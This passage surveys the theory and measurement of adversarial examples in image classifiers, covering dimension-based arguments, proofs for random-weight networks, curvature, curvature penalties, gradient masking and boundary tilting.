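where ζ is a constant close to 1 when $m$ is large. For a random 1% of the dimensions, this means that the radius must be about 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction in a 224 × 224 photograph, it must be more than 750,000 times that distance. The condition applies only to the boundary between one pair of classes at a time, so it allows sharp corners where several classes meet. It is sufficient for the ratio to hold but may not be necessary.

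To test the ratio on trained networks, the group used 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset. They divided the measured distances by the predicted ones, so a perfect prediction would give 1. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.01 when the search could use a quarter of the dimensions, and between 1.04 and 1.10 when it could use one hundredth. In the latter case, individual MNIST digits varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.34. In one demonstration, the group allowed only changes that combined the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. The resulting invisible message made a network label a photograph "pineapple".

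The smallest random subspaces in the published averages have one hundredth of the input dimensions, so the averages do not cover a single random direction, where the curvature condition is strictest. Fawzi and colleagues also estimated the curvature from two-dimensional slices through the boundary, and the estimate met their condition for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions. They acknowledge that these slices do not measure the κ in the theorem. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise, and found that their bounds accurately predicted the robustness of image networks.

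### Objections to the dimension argument

The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ explains why a network can tolerate random noise and still have adversarial examples. It does not explain why the nearest adversarial example is so close, because a classifier with a distant boundary would show the same factor. Tanay and Griffin (2016) criticize the argument on this basis in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They point out that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, the score $w \cdot x$ and the change to it both grow in proportion to the number of inputs $d$, so the ratio between them stays the same.

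They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51. A linear support vector machine made 2.7% errors at either size. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over the whole image, both are about 0.16 per pixel, and the changes were equally visible.

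The objection is correct for these images, but it depends on how the score grows. Without a constant term, the distance from $x$ to the boundary of a linear classifier is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\, |\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the weights and the image. Enlarging a digit by interpolation stretches the image and the weights in the same way, so the angle hardly changes. If the weights are instead unrelated to the image and average zero, positive and negative terms cancel in $w \cdot x$. The score then grows only with $\sqrt{d}$, while the aligned change grows with $d$, and more inputs do bring the boundary relatively closer. The experiment therefore rules out resolution as the cause of the vulnerability, but it doesn't cover larger inputs that contain new, independent detail.

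Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Its images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is always random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images per class learned to give the left half no weight and all pixels on the right equal weight. To reach the boundary from an image in the black class, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would then also see something between the two classes. This change has an L2 norm of about 35, compared with about 41 for the image itself. An aligned change is still about 71 times as effective as random noise, since 5,000 pixels count towards the score, but the classes are so far apart that the attacker still needs a clearly visible change.

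Tanay and Griffin admit that the example is artificial, but it refutes the claim that linearity and high dimension are enough on their own to make a classifier vulnerable. A linear classifier is vulnerable only if its score is small compared with the change in score an attacker can produce within the budget. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) attribute differences between tasks to classifiers that are too inflexible for the difficulty of the task. Separating black from white is easy enough for a linear function, so the toy classifier's robustness fits their explanation.

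Another objection is that the perturbations for MNIST and for photographs look different. Goodfellow and colleagues had used linear classifiers on MNIST as evidence for their account, but the changes that fool these classifiers are plainly visible. Tanay and Griffin show that they resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, so their relation to the task is understandable. The perturbation for GoogLeNet was far fainter and looked like meaningless high-frequency noise. A linear model of MNIST therefore reproduces the failure but doesn't explain how the changes to photographs can be so small. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data.

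### Networks with random weights

If the weights are random, the angle between them and the input is almost certain to be close to 90°. Several groups have used random weights to prove that a gradient search finds adversarial examples in nonlinear networks too. In these theorems, a network has a single output $f(x)$, whose sign is the prediction. Its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, scaled so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. The input is any fixed $x$, usually scaled to length $\sqrt{d}$ so that its typical coordinate has size 1.

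With this scaling, the output and the length of its gradient typically stay about the same size as $d$ grows. If the network were linear near $x$, DeepFool's first step, of length $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|$, would reach the boundary. This length is also roughly constant, so as a fraction of the input's length it is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times a constant that depends on the network. For a 224 × 224 photograph, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.26%. DeepFool's average of 0.19% for GoogLeNet is of the same order, but the comparison is loose because the constant is unknown.

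A real network is not linear, so the proofs must show that the gradient hardly changes during the step. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, state the condition as

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+v)\| \ll \|\nabla f(x)\| \quad \text{for all } v \text{ with } \|v\| \lesssim \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

The error of the linear estimate is at most the length of the step times the largest change in the gradient along the way. If the condition holds, a slightly longer step is certain to cross the boundary. The two-unit network whose search failed at its first starting point violates the condition because, when its second ReLU unit switches on, the gradient jumps from (2, 0) to (2, −3), a change larger than the original gradient. In a wide random network, each unit contributes only a small part of the gradient and a short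 step switches few units on or off, so the total gradient stays almost unchanged.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their search is gradient flow, which follows the gradient continuously as it changes direction, so the proof requires only that the gradient stay long. Most units that are active at $x$ stay active near it, and the weights connecting them keep the gradient above a fixed length. Following the gradient far enough must therefore change the sign of the output.

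Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough for networks with a single hidden layer. For smooth activation functions, the gradient changes at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, so the function is almost linear over a step of constant length. For ReLU networks, they also found a direction, computed from the weights alone, that works for any input. In their experiments with one hidden layer, a gradient step changed the output's sign for all 10,000 sampled inputs once the width and the input dimension exceeded 50. The step also worked on every sampled input for networks with up to six hidden layers, but deeper networks had to be larger.

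Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to several layers. The narrowest layer matters most in their proof, because the later layers receive only what passes through it. Earlier theorems had an upper limit on width, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022) removed that limit in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Their proof requires the function to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

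Image networks are usually convolutional, so they apply the same small set of weights at every position. The entries of a layer's full weight matrix are therefore not independent, and the earlier proofs don't apply. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) solves this with a Fourier decomposition, which splits each layer into small parts that can be analysed separately. For a large enough image, one gradient step changes the output's sign with at least 95% probability. An earlier proof for convolutional networks needed a larger perturbation and did not show how to find it.

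| Theorem | Main assumptions | Search | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, constant depth, each layer much narrower than the last | Gradient flow or very small steps | About $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, times a logarithmic factor |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, width less than exponential in $d$; for ReLU, also somewhat wider than $d$ | One step | Order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ |
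| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, constant depth, narrowest layer larger than a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step | Order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, with a constant that grows quickly with depth |
| Montanari and Wu | Constant depth, any large widths, almost any common activation | One step | $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, times a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation (not ReLU), constant depth, limited growth in width between layers | One step | Order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ if most input values are not close to zero |

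These distances are close to the smallest possible in general. Daniely and Mehalel note that changing the sign of even a random linear function almost always takes a perturbation of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$.

Every theorem except the one for a single hidden layer explicitly assumes constant depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of $d$ can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu regard this as a special case, since such a network gives every input the same label. If a deep random network gives each label to a substantial share of inputs, typical inputs must still lie near a decision boundary. However, the function becomes rougher with depth, so a single gradient step is less likely to cross it.

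### From random to trained weights

The theorems describe networks with random weights, before any training. They show that networks with these architectures are normally vulnerable even then, so vulnerability does not require overfitting or flawed data. They also explain why a simple search finds adversarial examples, which a proof of existence alone would not do.

Theorems about random networks do not establish that trained networks fail for the same reason. A random network has not learned to recognise anything, so a change in its output does not contradict an observed pattern. Training aligns the weights with patterns in the data, which can raise the score relative to the gradient and move the boundary further from the input. Frei, Vardi and colleagues conclude in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) that theorems about random weights cannot capture adversarial examples in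 trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that at least the distances remain similar in trained networks. They trained networks with two to eight layers to distinguish odd from even MNIST digits. They scaled each image to a length of 28, the square root of 784, which makes the theoretical scale $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ equal to 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. These distances match the theory in order of magnitude, but they could have a different cause.

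Frei and colleagues studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow on the weights. Their data form well-separated clusters, each with one of two labels, and the cluster centres are nearly at right angles to each other. Many settings of the weights fit such data, but training favours those that satisfy the optimality conditions for finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every network that satisfies these conditions classifies new examples well but has adversarial perturbations much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$, the scale of the distance between clusters. The same perturbation works for different inputs and different trained networks.

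The vulnerability in this setting is avoidable. Frei and colleagues show that another network of the same type classifies the data correctly and changes its answer only after a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d}$. Both networks have the same architecture and number of input dimensions, so the difference comes from the solution that training tends to reach. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir had earlier proved a similar result, but only for perturbations of the training examples, and mainly for datasets with fewer examples than input dimensions. Frei and colleagues remove both restrictions, although their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and data much simpler than photographs.

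## What the nonlinearity of the decision function changes

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linear account to replace the idea that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are extremely nonlinear. Szegedy and colleagues had called a network's output "a highly nonlinear function of its input" and suggested that adversarial examples form tiny pockets of the input space. A test set would almost never contain a point from such a pocket, but the pockets would be scattered densely, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so one would lie near almost every image.

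The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally true. A network's scores change continuously, so if an image has a positive margin, every input close enough to it gets the same label. How close an input has to be depends on how much the network can amplify a change.

### A limit on amplification

Szegedy and colleagues derived a limit on this amplification layer by layer. Multiplying by a layer's weight matrix $W_k$ lengthens a change by at most a factor $\|W_k\|$, the matrix's largest singular value. ReLU units cannot increase the difference between two inputs any further, and neither can max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Leaving aside normalisation layers, which have a limit of their own, the factors of the $K$ layers multiply:

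$$\|\phi(x+r) - \phi(x)\| \le L\,\|r\|, \qquad L = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of class scores. For AlexNet's eight weight layers, the factors are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, and their product $L$ is about 793,000. Two scores can move in opposite directions, so a change $r$ can reduce the margin between them by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|r\|$. For an image with a margin of 10, this limit rules out adversarial examples only within an L2 distance of about 0.00001. The ostrich images were about 2.5 from their originals.

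The limit is so loose because it is based on the worst case at every layer. To reach it, the change that the first layer stretches most would have to leave that layer in exactly the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through the network. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a small limit would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising each layer's factor during training.

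The calculation is also no evidence that nonlinearity is the cause, because the same layers without their ReLU units would form a linear function with the same limit. The limit applies to how steep the function can be, whereas a function is nonlinear if its gradient changes. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) works layer by layer to limit how fast the gradient can change, and adds this limit to the training loss as a penalty. If no layer can enlarge a change in its input, the limit for the whole network is a sum over the layers, which grows much more slowly with depth than a product would.

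### Linear pieces

A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as none of its units switches on or off. Each switch makes the gradient jump, so the units' thresholds cut the input space into pieces, each with its own linear function.

According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), the maximum number of pieces typically grows as a power of the network's width and exponentially with its depth and the number of inputs. Networks with random weights usually have far fewer.

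Inside one piece, the linear account holds exactly. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this to give a condition for adversarial examples in a two-class ReLU network $f$. If the piece around $x$ extends a little further than DeepFool's first step, $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|$, it contains an adversarial example. A large piece, a small score and a steep gradient all make this more likely. If the piece ends sooner, a search has to cross into other pieces, where the gradient may differ. This happened in the two-input network whose second unit was switched off at the start.

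### Gradients that resemble noise

In a deep network, the gradient can differ greatly between pieces. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues showed this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) using random networks with a single input and 200 ReLU units per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

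This happens because a gradient sums over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that any two inputs each activate half of the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both. A unit that is active for one input then has an even chance of being active for the other, so a path through $L$ layers that is active for one input is also active for the other with probability $1/2^L$. This is also the correlation between the two gradients. The correlation is about 0.001 after ten layers and less than one in ten million after 24.

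Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, preserve much more of the correlation. With batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a common mean and spread, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a network of 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding the input.

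These results do not show that a search for adversarial examples must fail in a deep network. They describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The calculation also compares two unrelated inputs, whereas an image and its adversarial copy differ very little and so should share many more active units. Still, the decorrelation of gradients with depth is a reason to check whether trained networks are linear enough for the linear account to apply. It is also consistent with the assumption of constant depth in the theorems about random weights.

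### Counting the pieces on a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear account directly. Their method finds every linear piece of a network along a straight line between two inputs. Along this line, the value entering each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. If the value is $q$ at the start and $q'$ at the end, any crossing is a fraction $-q/(q'-q)$ of the way along. The crossings divide the line into segments, and the method repeats the calculation for the next layer within each segment.

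They illustrate this with a small network that assesses loan applications by age and income. The line runs from a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 to the same person at 30, earning $50,000. Along it, the first unit's input rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero a third of the way along, while the second's falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at two thirds. These crossings divide the line into three pieces, and the network is linear on each.

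For image networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a line from each test image to an FGSM copy that the network classified differently. The line crossed many linear pieces, so the two images did not lie in the same one. The researchers also compared the number of pieces per unit of length with the number for a random change of the same size. In one set of results for ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of the FGSM number to the random one was 1.36, but the ratio was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the images.

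The number of linear pieces matters only if their slopes differ substantially. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image, which FGSM uses, with the gradient in each piece along the line, weighting each piece by its length. The mean error was above 250%, so they concluded that the linear approximation at the image describes the function poorly over this distance.

The experiment refutes the claim that an image and its adversarial copy lie in one linear piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that this claim is stronger than the linear account needs. FGSM had already changed the label of every copy they tested, so the gradient at the original image was good enough to follow in all these cases, despite the large errors. The change in a score $f$ along a step $\delta$ shows how this is possible:

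$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(x+t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

Only the part of the gradient that points along $\delta$ contributes to the change in score. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) at the image and (1, 2.5) further along. The difference is 250% of the original gradient's length, but a step along the first coordinate still changes the score exactly as predicted. An image has thousands of dimensions, so the gradient can change in many directions without affecting the score along $\delta$. The 250% figure includes these changes as well as the ones that do affect it.

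Another result in the same paper also suggests that counting pieces exaggerates the nonlinearity. On a line from a black image to a CIFAR-10 photograph, the smallest network had about 2,600 pieces on average and the largest about 14,100. The attribution method integrated gradients needs the average gradient along such a line. Excluding images that needed more than 1,000 evenly spaced samples, about 137 samples were enough to estimate the result to within 5% for the smallest network, and about 269 for the largest. The average gradient is therefore much more regular than the number of pieces suggests.

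Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input. Some of these networks were trained adversarially with PGD, and others with DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness. The experiment cannot show whether fewer pieces make a network robust, whether robustness leads to fewer pieces, or whether something else causes both.

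### How curvature moves the boundary

Curvature measures the combined effect of these changes in slope. Suppose an input moves in a straight line away from an image. Let $c$ be the margin at the image, $s$ the rate at which the margin initially falls, and κ the rate at which the fall becomes steeper. (This κ describes the margin along a line, not the shape of the boundary as in the theorem on random noise.) After a distance $r$, the margin is approximately

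$$m(r) = c - s\,r - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\, r^2$$

The boundary lies where the margin is zero. Solving the quadratic equation for the smallest positive $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{-s + \sqrt{s^2 + 2\kappa c}}{\kappa}$$

As κ approaches zero, this becomes $c/s$, the distance for a linear function. For $c = s = 1$, the distances are:

| κ | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
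| 12 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.2 |

A downward curvature of 4 halves the distance, while an upward curvature of 0.5 doubles it. With any stronger upward curvature, the margin never reaches zero in this direction. Nonlinearity can therefore cause or prevent an adversarial example within a given budget, depending on which way the function bends.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proved a version of this for all directions at once. They use the loss $\ell$ of a two-class network, which makes a mistake when the loss exceeds a threshold, and define $c$ as the gap between the loss and that threshold. The gradient of the loss is $g$. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs, its largest eigenvalue ν is the greatest upward curvature, and $u$ is the direction of that curvature. If the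 loss is quadratic near the image, the one-dimensional formula gives both a lower and an upper limit for the smallest change $r^*$ that causes a mistake. Let $R(s)$ be the distance that the formula gives for a slope of $s$ and a curvature of $\kappa = \nu$. Then

$$R(\|g\|) \le \|r^*\| \le R(|g \cdot u|)$$

The lower limit assumes the best case for an attacker, in which the steepest slope and the greatest curvature have the same direction. The upper limit is the distance an attacker needs when moving only along $u$. The limits are equal if $g$ points along $u$.

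In practice, the two directions were fairly close. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, their average cosine was 0.43 in an ordinarily trained network, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. With $c = \|g\| = 1$ and $\nu = 4$, a cosine of 0.43 means the smallest change is between 0.5 and 0.61.

### Measuring curvature in trained networks

The scores of a ReLU network have no curvature within a linear piece, so their second derivatives at a single point are no use. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compared the gradients at two points a short distance $h$ apart:

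$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

This estimates how the gradient changes in the direction $z$ and includes the effect of all the units that switch between the two points. They measured the curvature of a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, around 100 test images. Only a few directions had high curvature. After 20 more rounds of training on adversarial examples from DeepFool, the curvature was much lower.

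The additional training also changed how well different searches worked. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Search | Before additional training | After additional training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool for the L-infinity norm | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

These figures show how much an ordinary network's nonlinearity affects a search. Nearly every image had an adversarial example within the budget, but a single step missed it in more than a third of cases. Recomputing the gradient a few times found almost all of them. In the less curved network, one step did nearly as well as 20. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the network is more robust, yet simple attacks on it work about as well as complex ones.

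### Penalties on curvature

Lower curvature could be only a side effect of training on adversarial examples. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lowered the curvature without using any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\|\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2$$

The direction $z$ is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, because the curvature tends to be high there. The penalty requires only two backward passes per training step. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 8/255, with a 20-step PGD search:

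| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unchanged images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, after search | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, unchanged images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, after search | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, which is good evidence that curvature contributes to vulnerability. However, it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by more than 11 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that CURE may have been less robust than adversarial training because their quadratic approximation misses higher-order effects, or because they did not choose the best settings.

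Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised a more direct measure of nonlinearity. It is the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)\right|$$

For any change $\delta$ within the budget, it follows that

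$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

This inequality shows how linearity can cause adversarial examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, even though networks become more robust when training makes them more linear. An attacker can raise the loss through the slope, which is the first term, or through the departure from linearity, which is the second. A perfectly linear function has $\gamma = 0$ but is still vulnerable if its slope is steep compared with its margin. In the one-dimensional example, removing the curvature moves the boundary from 0.5 to 1, but moving it further requires a larger margin or a gentler slope.

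Qin and colleagues' local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both terms. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the better of their two LLR networks was 52.8% accurate under their strongest search, which targeted every wrong class in turn. A comparable adversarially trained network was 49.8% accurate. The adversarially trained network was slightly ahead under a weaker search, at 55.3% to 55.0%, so its accuracy fell more under the stronger one.

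The difference was larger on ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, LLR left 47.0% of 1,000 test images correctly classified, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR needed two search steps per training image instead of 30, which cut the training time on the same hardware from 36 hours to seven. At a budget of 16/255, the advantage disappeared, and every method classified fewer than 8% of the images correctly. Qin and colleagues doubt that this budget is suitable, because they noticed that changes of this size put recognisable parts of other objects into the image.

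They also re-tested CURE with their strongest search. One CURE network kept 37.6% accuracy, and their own version of the method kept 45.4%. These results confirm that the penalty made networks more robust, not just harder to attack with a 20-step PGD search.

### Recent measurements of curvature

Later work also finds lower curvature in more robust networks. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures the curvature of the boundary itself and reports that it increases with a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, and that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter. It leaves ReLU networks, the piecewise-linear kind used in most of the earlier experiments, to future work.

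*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) measures the curvature of the loss by the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to the input. This eigenvalue was generally smaller across the dataset when training used the paper's new loss, which is an upper bound on the usual adversarial loss. Lower curvature should also make attribution maps more stable, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026).

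Flatter is not always better for the individual units, however. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced ReLU with smooth functions whose sharpness they could adjust. One of these is

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\left(1 + e^{\alpha x}\right)$$

Its second derivative is greatest at zero, where it equals $\alpha/4$. As α grows, the bend becomes sharper and the function approaches ReLU. Yu and colleagues adversarially trained networks with three families of such functions and measured their robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Robustness was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and lower on either side of this range. They think that below the range, the units are too close to linear for the network to learn enough. The same range was best for two architectures, two datasets and three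 training methods.

This result does not contradict the benefits of a flatter loss, because the sharpness of a unit is not the curvature of the whole network. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline above 10 to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which affects how well training generalises, rather than the curvature with respect to the input, which determines the distance to the boundary. They trained each combination of settings only once, so small differences between neighbouring values may be due to chance. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) had already found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent a common problem in adversarial training, in which robustness to attacks on new images declines as training continues.

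### Gradient masking

Nonlinearity can also cause *gradient masking*, in which adversarial examples exist near an image but the gradient gives the search no useful direction. For example, with a margin of 1, a slope of 0.01 and a downward curvature of 40, the formula for the distance to the boundary gives 0.22, while a linear estimate gives 100. A search that relies on the linear estimate would therefore fail on an image that is easy to attack.

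*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, to see how often published defences depend on masking. The developers of each defence claimed that it resists attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine depended on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that follows from the design of the defence. The obfuscation took three forms, and attackers could overcome each one.

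*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes an operation without a usable derivative. (Balduzzi and colleagues used the same term for the noise-like gradients of deep networks.) For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. The rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues run the defence normally to compute the prediction, but replace the operation with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. If the operation changes the image only slightly, they can compute the gradient as if it did nothing. This gradient is inexact, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example.

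*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that randomly alter the network or the input each time the network runs. A gradient from a single run may point the wrong way, so the attack averages the gradient over many runs.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* occur when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one computation into the next, which makes the gradient extremely small or large. The attacker expresses the input in terms of different variables, for which the gradient has a normal size, and searches over those.

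With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the budgets that the developers had chosen. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defences and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the developers had combined theirs with adversarial training. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, both forms of adversarial training, kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

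A network can also learn to mask its gradient without being designed to. Qin and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples from PGD searches of different lengths. With only one or two steps, the error γ of the linear approximation was around 10, and the loss around an image became jagged. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1. The networks trained with one or two steps learned to defeat short searches, but while they classified about 84% of unchanged images correctly, they classified none correctly under the strongest search. Those trained with four or more steps still classified about 46% correctly under that search. A penalty on γ alone prevented the masking, and a network trained with this penalty and only two search steps reached 44.5% under the strongest search. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) later used a similar penalty against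 *catastrophic overfitting*, in which training with single-step attacks suddenly stops protecting a network from longer ones.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search has failed because of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which suggests that the longer search has got stuck.
- An attack that does not use the network's gradient succeeds more often than one that does.
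- An attack without any limit on the size of the change does not always succeed, although it could replace the image with one from another class.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

CURE passes the first two tests. One of its networks had an accuracy of 41.4% after 20 PGD steps, 41.1% after 100, and 44.5% after a search that did not use gradients. However, passing such tests does not rule out gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues note that their list may not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat it as complete. They argue that it can miss masking in defences that add random noise inside the network.

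Masking continues to distort evaluations. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that, after ordinary training, networks that read marks on voting ballots were often so confident that the computer rounded their gradients to zero. One of them also showed the fifth warning sign, because a larger budget did not consistently produce more successes. A modified version of AutoAttack's score-ratio loss restored a usable gradient. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that standard tools compute incorrect gradients through the image generator in *diffusion-based purification*, a defence that uses the generator to clean an input before classifying it. The review also reports that no single test procedure yet covers both deterministic and randomised defences as well as multimodal models and AI agents.

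## How close the decision boundary lies to the data

Steep slopes and curvature explain how a search crosses a nearby decision boundary, but not why training leaves the boundary so near to ordinary photographs. Several explanations start from the *data manifold*, the low-dimensional set in input space near which natural inputs lie. Picking the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at random almost always produces coloured static, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than static does. Training corrects errors only on photographs, so in directions in which photographs hardly vary, the boundary can come very close to them without causing an error on any training or test image.

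### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin showed how this happens in a linear classifier. Suppose each input has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, with one class around $x_1 = 1$ and the other around $x_1 = -1$. The function $f(x) = x_1$ separates the classes, and its boundary is 1 away from the point (1, 0). Tilting the boundary by an angle θ gives

$$f_\theta(x) = x_1 \cos\theta + x_2 \sin\theta$$

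On the data, $x_2$ is zero, so the score is $x_1 \cos\theta$. For any tilt below 90°, the score has the same sign as $x_1$, so no label changes, but the distance to the boundary is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. At a tilt of 80°, the boundary is 0.17 away from (1, 0). The nearest point on it is (0.97, −0.17), so an attacker can reach it while barely changing $x_1$, the only value that distinguishes the classes.

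Real data vary at least a little in every direction, so tilting the boundary usually changes some labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated the share of labels that change for normally distributed data whose standard deviation in the tilt direction is a thousandth of that in the other direction. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs, but it brings the boundary to about 16% of its previous distance from the data.

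They found that overfitting can cause such a tilt. In their toy problem of telling black from white half-images, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. A support vector machine allowed to misclassify some training images kept almost the same weights as before. One that had to fit every training image did so by using accidental differences between the noisy ones, which tilted its boundary strongly. Barely visible, noise-like changes then fooled it. A linear classifier can therefore have adversarial perturbations as faint and meaningless as GoogLeNet's.

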